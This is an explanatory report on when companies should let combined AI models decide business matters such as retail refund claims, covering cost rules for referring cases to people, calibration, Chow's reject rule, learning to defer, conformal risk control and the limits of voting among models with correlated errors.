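# Delegating business decisions to combined AI models: risks, controls and conditions

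## What it means to hand a business decision to an AI system

Companies make many small decisions about customers, workers, suppliers and accounts, such as whether to approve a loan, which applicants to interview, what price to show and whether to pay a refund. An automated decision system is software whose output takes effect on one of these parties, whether or not a person approves it first. Many contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. In a combined system, two or more models, often alongside fixed rules, divide the work or check one another. A company delegates when it gives the system authority to make a class of decisions that take effect without prior human approval.

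Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 refund claims a month, averaging $80 each, for a total of $800,000. One model extracts the facts from the customer's message, a photograph and the order record. A second model scores the risk of fraud, and a third decides whether to pay. An agent, which is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, then pays the approved claims. Human review costs $4 a claim, so reviewing every claim would cost $40,000 a month, or 5% of the amount claimed.

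### The four parts of a decision

Paying or refusing a claim involves a prediction (how likely the claim is to be valid), a judgement of what each possible outcome is worth to the retailer, a choice between the options, and an action that carries the choice out. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, put the first three into a formula. A decision maker picks an action x without knowing the true state of the world, θ. A prediction supplies a signal s, which sharpens the probabilities of the possible states into F(θ|s). The best action is the one that maximises

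∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ|s),

where u(x, θ) is the payoff from taking action x when the state is θ. Textbook decision theory takes u as given. Agrawal and his co-authors instead assume that somebody has to work it out, at a cost in time and effort, and "judgment" is their name for that work. Their example is a bank looking at a card transaction. If the bank is certain that the transaction is honest or fraudulent, the answer is obvious. Once it is uncertain, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a fraud through.

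With refunds too, the same prediction can lead to different decisions, depending on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the models estimate a 70% chance that a claim is valid. Paying it carries a 30% chance of losing $80, an expected loss of $24. If the retailer estimates that wrongly refusing an honest customer costs it $150 in lost future business, refusing carries an expected loss of $105, so it should pay. If it expects most such customers to appeal instead, at a cost of $20, refusing carries an expected loss of $14, so it should refuse.

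Of the parts of a decision, learned components supply prediction most readily. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, published an account of the "anatomy of a decision" in which judgement, data and action all remained, for now, with people. Since then, AI systems have begun to take actions too. The retailer's agent makes payments, and a fixed rule or a model can make the choice. The company still has to set limits on the action, such as a maximum payment and the accounts the agent may use.

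Judgement is harder to hand over. The economists' model assumes that it requires a human, but they did not test this, and a language model (a model trained on text, which can read and write ordinary prose) can propose a figure for the cost of an angry customer. But the retailer bears the loss, and past claims can't establish how much weight it should give to refusing an honest person. A language model that receives a claim and a refund policy, and returns only "pay" or "refuse", combines prediction, judgement and choice. Its answers imply some weighting of the two possible mistakes, paying a false claim and refusing an honest one. That weighting comes from the model's training and the wording of its instructions, and quite possibly nobody at the retailer chose it.

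### From scorecards to agents

Software took over these parts at different times. In the late 1950s American lenders began to buy statistical scorecards, which automated the prediction by turning an applicant's details into points. Rule engines automated the choice by applying conditions that staff had written, such as "refund if the order is under 30 days old and below $50". Rules like this also dominated AI research in the 1960s and 1970s. Agrawal and colleagues recount that by the 1980s it was clear that they were too simple for many real settings, and most research funding ended. Researchers then turned to systems that learn from examples. By the 2000s companies routinely used written rules alongside learned scores for high-volume decisions.

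Much of that machinery is still in use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, accounted for 32% of reported uses of AI, and transformers, the design behind language models, for 10%. Language-model agents are newer and, unlike scorecards, can read untidy material and take action. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 organisations, 352 of them financial firms. Of the financial firms, 52% were adopting agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots.

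### Ways of combining models

The retailer's system is a chain, in which each model works on the previous model's output. Chains are easy to build and follow, but mistakes accumulate. If each of the three models is right 98% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and any one mistake spoils the result, the chain is right about 94% of the time. That leaves nearly 600 spoiled claims a month.

In a vote, several models answer the same question and the majority answer is used. If three models were each wrong on 5% of claims and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 73 of every 10,000 claims, compared with 500 for a single model. If the models are wrong on the same claims, voting does not reduce errors.

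In a cascade, a cheap model answers the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a stronger model. If the cheap model costs one cent a claim, the stronger one costs 20 cents, and the cheap one passes on 15% of claims, then processing 10,000 claims a month costs $400, compared with $2,000 for sending them all to the stronger model. A cascade cannot correct cases that the cheap model gets wrong with high confidence, because they never reach the stronger model.

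Banks have long required one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it. In the software equivalent, one model (the maker) produces an output and another (the checker) approves, rejects or scores it. Suppose the maker decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. If the checker catches 300 of those errors, 200 wrong decisions still get through. If it also rejects 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, or 190, a person or another system has to resolve all 490 rejected decisions.

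The loosest arrangement is a team of agents that divide a task and send one another messages, sometimes under a coordinating agent. One might query the warehouse while another writes to the customer and a third calculates a partial refund. Nobody fixes the order of steps in advance, so two similar claims can go through different steps. This makes a team more adaptable than a chain but also harder to test.

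### Who looks at the decision, and when

Human review means that a person examines a decision before it takes effect and can change it. Monitoring means that people or software check decisions after they take effect and can correct or stop the system. Full delegation means that the system decides every case in the class without anyone approving it beforehand, which rules out human review but still allows monitoring.

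Deferral, where the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, is a middle course between reviewing every case and reviewing none. If the retailer's system decides 9,000 claims a month and defers 1,000, human review costs $4,000 instead of $40,000. Which cases to defer depends on how the cost of a review compares with the loss it is likely to prevent. An override occurs when a person replaces the system's decision with their own.

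Monitoring works best where the company can undo a mistake. It can still pay a wrongly refused customer who complains a week later, but it usually can't recover money sent to a fraudster. Mistakes also accumulate quickly at high volume. The retailer's agent handles about 333 claims a day, so a fault that staff notice after three days has already affected about 1,000 claims, worth $80,000 in total.

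Having a person in the process does not by itself amount to review in this sense. *Humans at the Helm of AI*, a 2026 report by HFS Research with the technology firm Altimetrik, surveyed 505 senior executives at very large companies. Asked for their top three ways of building trust in AI, 53% chose human involvement in decisions, making it the most common answer. Only 18% said that leaders and teams could clearly see how the AI arrived at its decisions. Someone who cannot see why the system recommends refusing a claim can still approve the refusal, but has little basis for changing it.

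### What it means for the system to be wrong

The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong. For the retailer, it does not distinguish between refusing a valid claim and paying an invalid one. The table compares three invented systems, assuming that 400 of the 10,000 monthly claims are invalid and that paying an invalid claim costs $80. The last two columns apply the two valuations of a wrong refusal used above.

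| Refund system | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid | Error rate | Monthly loss, wrong refusal at $150 | Monthly loss, wrong refusal at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 100 | 3% | $38,000 | $12,000 |
| Lenient | 50 | 250 | 3% | $27,500 | $21,000 |
| Pays every claim | 0 | 400 | 4% | $32,000 | $32,000 |

The strict and lenient systems have the same error rate, and which one is better depends entirely on the judgement about what each kind of mistake costs. If a wrong refusal costs $150, the strict system does worse than paying everybody, even though it makes fewer mistakes. Wrong refusals are also harder for the retailer to notice, because some fraud comes to light later, but an honest customer who is refused may just shop elsewhere.

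Deferral and cascades both rely on the model's stated confidence, so they work well only if that confidence matches how often the model is right. This match is called calibration. Suppose the model marks 1,000 claims as 95% likely to be valid. If it is well calibrated, about 950 of them will be. If only 850 are, the retailer pays 100 more bad claims than it expected, which costs it $8,000. Good calibration is not enough, though. Because 96% of this retailer's claims are valid, a model that gave every claim a 96% chance of being valid would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the claims that a person should see.

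Calibration can also decay through distribution shift, a change between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it now handles. If word spreads online that the retailer pays easily, the share of invalid claims might double from 4% to 8%, while valid and invalid claims each look much as they did before. By Bayes' rule, claims that the model still marks as 95% likely to be valid would then be valid only about 90% of the time. Wrong payments in that group would double, although the software hasn't changed and the scores look the same. Convincing fake photographs of broken goods would do more damage, because they would make the evidence itself less reliable.

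### How many companies let AI decide

Survey figures on delegation range from a few per cent to more than half, mostly because the questions differ. Roy (2026), in *Not quite automatic*, an S&P Global analysis from February 2026, reported that 46% of organisations used AI to optimise decisions and that 22% had a fully automated system with little or no routine human involvement. The most common arrangement was for AI only to inform the decision. Roy gives no sample size. The executives whom HFS Research surveyed placed their companies on a scale:

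| How the company uses AI | Share of 505 executives |
|---|---|
| Mostly for insights or recommendations | 23% |
| To automate defined tasks under human oversight | 31% |
| In multi-step work, with control shared between people and software | 19% |
| With partial autonomy in selected processes | 20% |
| With high autonomy in critical workflows | 7% |

Survey questions about any delegation at all produce much higher figures. The consulting firm EY (2026) released its first survey on trust in AI agents on 3 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% of the 1,754 senior business and government leaders surveyed said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Fewer said they let agents start financial transactions (21%) or sign and execute contracts (19%). Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their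 AI controls need to work better*, reported on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Depending on the type of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review or complete whole processes without approval. That question also covers a good deal of ordinary automation, and the answers reflect what managers believe their systems do.

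Companies are more cautious about core operations and about what an agent may access. Lichtenberg (2025) reported on a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders, sponsored by two sellers of such technology, in which 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported that 90% of retailers limit agents to looking things up. By that measure, a retailer whose agent pays refunds is in a small minority. Refunds are nonetheless close to the kind of decision Roy considers safe to automate: frequent, simple, low in risk and usually reversible.

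Counting uses of AI instead of companies gives an even lower figure. In the Bank of England survey, 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those answers date from 2024, before most firms had agents to delegate to. The 2026 edition asks about agents, and the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expects the results by the end of the year.

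## The theory of when to delegate and when to refer a case to a person

Referring a refund claim to a person costs money, and the person may still get it wrong. Let p_m be the probability that the machine decides a given claim wrongly, p_h the probability that a reviewer does, C the cost of a wrong decision and r the cost of a review. The expected cost is p_m × C if the machine decides and p_h × C + r if a reviewer does. Dividing both by C gives a simple rule: let the machine decide when

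p_m < p_h + r/C.

Suppose reviewers at the refund desk get 2% of claims wrong, a review costs $4 and a wrong decision costs $80. The threshold is then 2% + 4/80, or 7%, so the machine is still the cheaper choice when it is three times as likely as a reviewer to make a mistake.

| Cost of a wrong decision | r/C | Machine decides if its error probability is below |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | 22% |
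| $80 | 5% | 7% |
| $800 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| $8,000 | 0.05% | 2.05% |

For an $8,000 claim, the price of a review hardly matters, and the decision to refer depends almost entirely on whether the machine or the human reviewer is more likely to be wrong. High stakes alone therefore don't justify human review. Referring the claim saves $76 on average if the machine has a 3% chance of being wrong, but adds $44 to the expected cost if that chance is 1.5%. The company also needs a great many cases to estimate both error rates to within a fraction of a percentage point, as this decision requires.

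The rule applies to the chance of error on each claim, not to the system's average. A system that is wrong on 5% of claims overall passes the 7% test, but if it is wrong on 1% of the easy half and 9% of the hard half, the retailer saves $1.60 on each hard claim it refers. If there are too few reviewers for all the referred claims, they should start with those where (p_m − p_h) × C − r, the saving from review, is largest. An $800 claim with a 6% chance of error (a saving of $28) then comes before an $80 claim with a 30% chance (a saving of $18.40).

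### Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases

Engineers who built pattern-recognition machines faced the same choice between answering and declining to answer. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the standard solution. The machine estimates the probability of each possible answer and picks the most likely one. One minus that probability is its chance of being wrong. The machine rejects the case if this chance is at least c, the cost of rejecting a case as a fraction of the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no decision with c = 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. Estimates of 88% and 96% lead to the same answer, so the estimates need to be accurate mainly around the thresholds.

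The cost rule for the refund desk is a version of Chow's rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives Chow's threshold as the extra cost of abstaining divided by the extra cost of an error, both measured against the cost of a correct answer. At the refund desk, an error costs $80. Referral costs $5.60, made up of $4 for the review and 2% of $80 for the reviewer's own mistakes, so the threshold is 7%. If the reviewer never erred, it would be 5%.

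*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general rule that allows for mistakes of unequal cost. The machine should reject a case, which here means referring it to a person, when the expected loss is at least the cost of rejection. Suppose paying an invalid claim costs $80, refusing a valid one costs $150, and reviewers get 2% of both kinds wrong. The machine should then pay when a claim is more than about 91% likely to be valid, refuse when it is less than about 4% likely, and refer the rest. If both mistakes cost $80, the cut-offs would be 93% and 7%, so the higher cost of wrongful refusals leaves fewer claims for the machine to refuse by itself.

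Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 7% to 6% refers another 200 claims. If the probabilities are right, the machine would have got 12 to 14 of those claims wrong. Reviewers would get four wrong, so the change would prevent 8 to 10 errors, worth $640 to $800. The reviews would cost $800, so lowering the threshold would not save money.

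All this assumes exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and got better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. A retailer could similarly use past claims to tune one threshold for paying and another for refusing.

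Chow's rule does not cover the uncertainty that arises when a case is very unlike the training data. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls rejecting such cases novelty rejection, and distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, which is for cases where mistakes are more likely. A new type of forged receipt might get a confident score because the training data contained nothing like it. Catching it requires a separate check of how unusual the claim is.

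### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumes every referral costs the same, but reviewers are better at some claims than others. Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of claims about clothes that don't fit and 8% of claims about damaged jewellery. If reviewers are wrong on 1% of the clothing claims and 10% of the jewellery claims, the referral thresholds are 6% and 15%. The retailer should then refer the clothing claims and let the model decide the jewellery claims, whereas a single 7% threshold would refer both.

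Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how a model can learn this from records. Each record must include what the model could see, the right answer and the expert's answer. The method adds "refer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training rewards the right answer on every case, and also rewards "refer" on cases that the expert got right. They proved that the ideal solution to this problem is to refer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Their analysis also allows a cost for each consultation. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of referral as a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed charge. For the retailer, the multiple is C and the fixed charge is r, which gives the cost rule again, with p_h varying from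 case to case.

Training the two parts together also lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases that a simple model cannot fit at the same time. A model trained alone does badly on both. If an expert handles one group perfectly, joint training can fit the model to the other.

The proof concerns an ideal model with unlimited data, and it assumes that new cases and reviewers behave like those in the records. Reviewers who used to see every claim may perform differently once they see only the hard ones. The method also requires the right answer to each past case, but a retailer may never find out which of its refusals were wrong.

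### How overconfidence breaks the rule

A company that can't observe p_m can ask the model how sure it is, but the model may be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six laboratories on question answering and found that they gave 120 of their 167 wrong answers with more than 80% confidence. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. If a refund model were this overconfident, the retailer would estimate a 2% chance of error, well under the 7% threshold, and let the model decide. The true expected cost would be $14.40 a claim, compared with $5.60 for referral. On an $8,000 claim, the mistake would cost $1,276 on average.

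If a model is overconfident by a consistent amount, a company can correct for it by checking how often the model was right in the past at each confidence level. That doesn't work when confidence is unrelated to accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on identifying a young author's answer. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether the model was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. This was one unusual task, and refund claims may be easier to judge, but a retailer would have to check that on its own claims.

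A company also cannot assume that a better or newer model is better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Newer models were not always an improvement, although two beat the human tester on a score that rewards honest probabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident, which wastes money on unnecessary referrals. If a model with a 3% chance of error reports 10%, the retailer pays $5.60 to refer a claim when letting the model decide would have cost $2.40 on average.

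A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in that activity, almost unrelated to the models' stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal reduced calibration error considerably. But this requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a closed model usually lacks.

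### Conformal risk control

Another approach is to use the confidence score only to rank cases and to set the threshold from observed losses. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for this with a mathematical guarantee. The retailer could apply it as follows.

1. Collect n past claims with known right answers that the model did not train on.
2. Choose a dial, λ, that makes the system more cautious as it rises. Here λ is the confidence the machine needs before it may decide a claim.
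3. Define a loss with a known maximum, B. Here the loss is $80 if the machine decides a claim wrongly, and zero if it decides correctly or refers the claim.
4. Choose a target, α, for the average loss per claim.
5. Pick the smallest λ for which (total loss on the past claims + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α. If no setting passes, use the most cautious one.

With 1,000 past claims and a target of $1, the total loss on those claims can be at most $921. The retailer therefore picks the lowest confidence requirement at which the machine gets no more than 11 of the 1,000 wrong. The expected loss on the next claim is then at most $1, however badly calibrated the model is.

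The proof groups the next claim with the n earlier ones. If all n + 1 claims were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so a threshold that keeps the group's average loss below α also keeps the new claim's expected loss below α. The retailer doesn't yet know the new claim's loss, so the procedure adds the largest possible loss, B, to the total, which can only make the threshold more cautious.

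With a poor model, the procedure still has to refer many claims to a person. If the machine is wrong on 5% of claims regardless of its confidence, reducing errors to 11 in 1,000 requires referring about 78% of claims. Larger possible losses require more past claims. With a maximum loss of $8,000 and the same $1 target, the retailer needs at least 7,999 past claims, without a single error, before it can let the machine decide anything.

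The guarantee requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this condition lets the procedure search from the boldest setting towards the most cautious and stop at the first one that passes. The condition can easily fail if the retailer also counts reviewers' mistakes, because a stricter setting can increase the loss by sending reviewers claims that they get wrong and the machine would have got right. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without the condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. One remedy is to assign each setting the highest loss found at that setting or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers another for procedures whose chosen setting is stable under small changes in the data.

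The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of cases doesn't shift, but fraudsters who learn what the system accepts will shift it. Angelopoulos and colleagues correct for known shifts, but for arbitrary ones their guarantee loosens by an amount that grows with the size of the shift and the maximum loss.

Finally, the guarantee holds on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the average is over possible sets of past cases as well as new ones, so an unlucky sample of past cases can still produce a lax threshold. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) points out that an agent's overall loss can stay within its limit while its errors in one rare field, such as the recipient or account of a payment, exceed theirs. It proposes a separate guarantee for each type of field.

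Researchers are now applying the method to agents and combined systems. *CORA* (2026) uses it to keep the rate at which a phone-operating agent carries out harmful actions within a limit set by the user. Calibrating each model in a cascade separately isn't enough. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that existing guarantees don't establish how separate checks on each stage would control the risk of the whole cascade.

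### Formal models of delegation

The methods so far take the machine as given and determine which cases it should decide. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines how to build the machine when a person will choose what to hand over. The person and the machine see different facts about a case. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and she can only hand over whole categories. The loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the correct one. In one example, the person recognises four categories, and the same action is correct for every case in category 3.

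| Average loss | Person | Ordinary machine | Machine designed for hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Category 2 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| Category 3 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| Category 4 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| All cases, with the person keeping category 3 | 204 (person alone) | 54.5 | 5.3 |

The ordinary machine is designed to do well on everything, but accommodating category 3 makes its answers worse in the other categories. The redesigned machine ignores category 3, which the person handles perfectly. It would do worse than the ordinary machine if it worked alone, with an average loss of 268 against 202, but it works far better with the person. A company that picks the model with the best overall test score may therefore be picking the wrong one for working with a person.

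Greenwood and colleagues proved that the advantage of a purpose-built delegate can be arbitrarily large. They also proved that finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, though they found efficient methods for some important special cases. Repeatedly redesigning the machine around the cases people hand over improves it, but may stop short of the best design. In their model, a seller who wants users to hand over as many decisions as possible can leave them much worse off than the best design would. The results assume that every case has one correct action and that the person knows whether they or the machine does better in each category, which managers often don't know.

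Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, dropped the assumption that the person knows the delegate well. She may be unsure of its values, the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach (the options and problems it can get to). They proved that she should hand over every kind of decision only if learning the delegate's exact beliefs and values would make her adopt its preferences between actions, which is a very demanding condition.

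Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose someone thinks rain is 50% likely, while a forecaster always says 60% when it will rain and 40% when it won't. She should let the forecaster handle her bets on rain, even though she would sometimes accept a bet that the forecaster turns down. Access to more options can also justify delegation by itself. In another example, Alice can choose among three gambles, and Bob can choose among the same three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs, aims and decision rule, but Alice averages 0.67 per gamble and Bob 1.90. She would gain by delegating to him even if he charged a modest fee. A purchasing agent that can compare 500 suppliers where a buyer can compare ten has a similar advantage, although it also has access to worse deals.

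The theorems assume that both sides have coherent beliefs and maximise expected utility. The researchers accept that this is rarely true of real AI systems. Two of their three worked examples contain arithmetic errors, but the theorems do not depend on the examples. The researchers also observe that learning whom to trust by trial and error works less well as the stakes rise.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, starts from a limited supply of review. His "minimum sufficient oversight principle" is to use the least oversight that still meets a quality target. One result gives the share of cases that people must review:

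(target quality − raw quality) / ((1 − raw quality) × catch rate),

where raw quality is how often the model is right before anyone corrects it, and the catch rate is the share of errors that reviewers fix. If the refund model is right on 95% of claims and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, a 98% target requires them to review 75% of claims. A 99% target requires reviewing all of them, and no amount of review reaches 99.5%. In that situation Azevedo's answer is not to delegate until the company has a better model, better reviewers or a simpler task. The formula assumes that review is spread evenly, so concentrating it on doubtful claims should reduce the burden.

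He also describes "masking", in which corrections hide a model's decline. If the refund model's accuracy fell from 95% to 90% under full review, the accuracy of the final decisions would fall only from 99% to 98%. The model would be making twice as many mistakes, but a manager who looked only at final results might even give it more authority. Azevedo advises recording the model's answers both before and after correction.

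Masking follows from simple arithmetic, but Azevedo's central formula for distributing delegated work is less convincing. It gives the largest share to tasks the model gets right about 75% of the time, and less than a third as much to tasks it gets right 99% of the time. The cost rule would instead hand over the most reliable tasks first. The two differ because Azevedo assumes, without proof, a particular way to measure the cost of oversight. He does prove a limit on how much a reviewed system can reliably deliver, for yes-or-no outcomes and review that ignores past results. His tests consist of one partly reconstructed software project and simulations built on the same assumptions.

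### Where the cost rule runs into trouble

Some decisions, such as paying a fraudster, can't be undone, while others can be at least partly corrected. The rule can account for this difference through C, which should be the loss that remains after any correction. Suppose a wrongly refused customer costs the retailer $150, but 60% of such customers complain and the retailer can then put things right at a total cost of $20. The average cost falls to $72, and the threshold rises from 4.7% to 7.6%.

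When a high-stakes decision is irreversible, the rule still favours whoever makes fewer mistakes, because a person's mistake is just as permanent as a machine's. Many people conclude that irreversible decisions belong with humans, but irreversibility is instead a reason to wait for more information. Suppose the machine has a 3% chance of being wrong about an $8,000 payment, an expected loss of $240, and a reviewer would bring the expected cost down to $164. If holding the payment for two days costs $10 and new information cuts the machine's chance of error to 1%, the expected cost falls to $90, which is lower than for either immediate choice. Irreversibility also makes it more dangerous to rely on a poorly known error rate, because the company can't repair the damage while it learns.

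Rare catastrophes are harder to handle because their probability can't be read from the records. Suppose one claim in a million triggers a fault that costs $10 million. That adds $10 to the expected cost of every claim, enough to justify a $4 review of each one if reviewers would catch the fault. Yet at 120,000 claims a year, the chance of a full year without the fault is about 89%. Conformal risk control would need about ten million loss-free past claims to guarantee an average loss of at most $1 per claim.

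Expected cost can also be the wrong measure, because a company that goes bankrupt can't make the loss back on later claims. A single software fault can affect every claim in a day, while individual reviewers' mistakes tend to be more scattered. It is usually safer to limit the possible loss, for instance by capping each payment and each day's total, than to rely on an estimate of a one-in-a-million probability.

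The rule does not specify whose losses to include in C. If a wrongly refused customer costs the retailer $20, the retailer's threshold is 22%. If the customer also loses the $80 refund, the total cost is $100 and the threshold drops to 6%. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore let the machine decide many refusals that should have gone to a person. The gap is likely to be larger for a rejected job applicant, whose loss may be many times the employer's. Legal liability can shift some of this cost to the company, but how much an outsider's loss should count can't be settled mathematically.

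When a decision has no agreed right answer, p_m has no clear meaning. For example, two sensible managers could disagree about whether a retailer should give a refund outside its policy as a gesture of goodwill. If the company scores the model against one manager's past decisions, it measures agreement with that manager. A model that disagrees with her 15% of the time may be no worse than a colleague who does the same. The company can partly solve this by writing a policy and counting departures from it as errors, but somebody still has to choose the policy, and they can't use an error rate to do so.

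### Decisions reserved to people

Some people hold that humans should keep certain decisions however accurate machines become. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law, under which Congress must give expert agencies a guiding principle when it delegates power to them, and must be especially explicit on questions of major importance. He suggests that some matters, such as thresholds for critical AI risks and the military use of autonomous AI, might be best marked as non-delegable, or delegated only with substantial human instruction and oversight. His reasons are legitimacy and the significance of these matters for human life. His argument is about AI governance and applies to companies only by analogy. The nearest business equivalents might be dismissing an employee or refusing to pay for life-saving treatment.

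In a company, the argument for having a person decide depends less on accuracy than on what the company owes the person affected. Someone who loses a job can reasonably want the decision to come from a person who considered their situation, can explain the decision and can answer for it, even if a model would make fewer errors.

The cost rule can express a moderate version of this view. Let v be the value of having a person decide, apart from any effect on accuracy. The machine should then decide only when

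p_m < p_h + (r − v)/C.

Suppose a wrongful dismissal costs $50,000 in all, a review costs $200 and managers are wrong 5% of the time. If human judgement has no value in itself (v = 0), the decision should be delegated when the machine's error rate is below 5.4%. If v is $2,000, that threshold falls to 1.4%. If v is above $2,700, the decision should stay with a person even if the machine never makes a mistake. Anyone who would reserve dismissals for people whatever the error rates is in effect setting v above $2,700, or denying that it can be expressed in money.

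One reply is that this principle harms the people whose cases human decision-makers get wrong. If managers would get 5% of 1,000 cases wrong and a machine 2%, reserving the decisions for managers means 30 more people are wrongly treated. Caputo himself accepts that relying on others' greater competence is not always a bad idea, and cites research suggesting that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges.

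A second reply is that people can keep responsibility without deciding every case. Managers could write the criteria, approve the system, hear appeals and answer for the results. Caputo describes a similar arrangement in administrative law, where courts often can't judge whether an expert agency was right but can require it to give its true reasons and consider the evidence. Those who would reserve decisions for people can answer that an appeal comes after the harm, and that a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

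The case for reserving a decision for a person seems strongest where there is no agreed right answer, because the machine cannot then have a lower error rate that might outweigh the value of an accountable human choice. The case is weak for questions such as whether a parcel arrived, where the customer mainly needs a correct answer.

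## Why several models can make the same mistake

The cost rule requires p_m, the chance that the system is wrong about a case. In a combined system, this chance depends on how often each model is wrong and on whether the models are wrong about the same cases. Models have correlated errors when they are wrong about the same cases more often than they would be by chance.

A chain of five steps, each right 98% of the time, fails on 9.6% of claims (1 − 0.98⁵) if errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result. If three models are each wrong on 10% of claims and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%, because exactly two models are wrong on 2.7% and all three on 0.1%. If their errors are identical, the vote is wrong on 10%, the same as a single model.

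Overlapping errors lower a chain's overall failure rate. If all five steps fail on the same 2% of claims, perhaps those with unreadable photographs, the chain fails on only that 2%. Overlap is harmful when a company relies on one model to correct another, as in a vote or a maker and checker pair. In teams of agents, the agents can also pass errors to one another through their messages.

### The limit on adding models

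Suppose a retailer averages the fraud scores of n models. If each score's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average's error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging the scores of more models reduces the error specific to each model but not the error they share. If each score is typically off by 10 points and the correlation between the models' errors, ρ, is 0.4, averaging five scores reduces the typical error to 7.2 points, and adding more models can't bring it below 6.3. Averaging n models reduces error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) models with independent errors, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2.5 in this example.

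Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Independent voters with the same error profiles would have been right about 94% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two similar tests the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, so a company that skips human review whenever its models are unanimous may be taking more risk than it thinks. People often disagree on these questions, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Voting may work better on clearer questions, but the nine models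 also counted as only about two independent votes when they picked the better of two responses.

Yes-or-no votes have a similar limit. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) proved that under a standard statistical model of correlated errors, the error rate of even the best method of combining votes levels off above zero as voters are added. They measured an average correlation of 0.55 between AI models on medical questions. This is the correlation between the hidden variables that determine whether each voter errs in the statistical model, and it is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. With that correlation and voters who are each wrong 10% of the time, the combined error rate cannot fall below 4.2% however many vote, which is worse than three independent voters with the same individual error rate would do.

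Knowing how strongly each pair of models is correlated isn't enough to predict how well a vote will work. Suppose three models each get 10 of 100 claims wrong, and every pair shares four of those errors. If all three models share the same four errors, a majority vote gets four claims wrong. If no error is common to all three, the vote gets 12 wrong, which is more than any one model gets wrong alone.

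| Which claims the pairs share | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same four for every pair | 4 | 4 |
| A different four for each pair | 0 | 12 |

In the second case the vote does worse than any one of its members, although at least one model is right about every claim.

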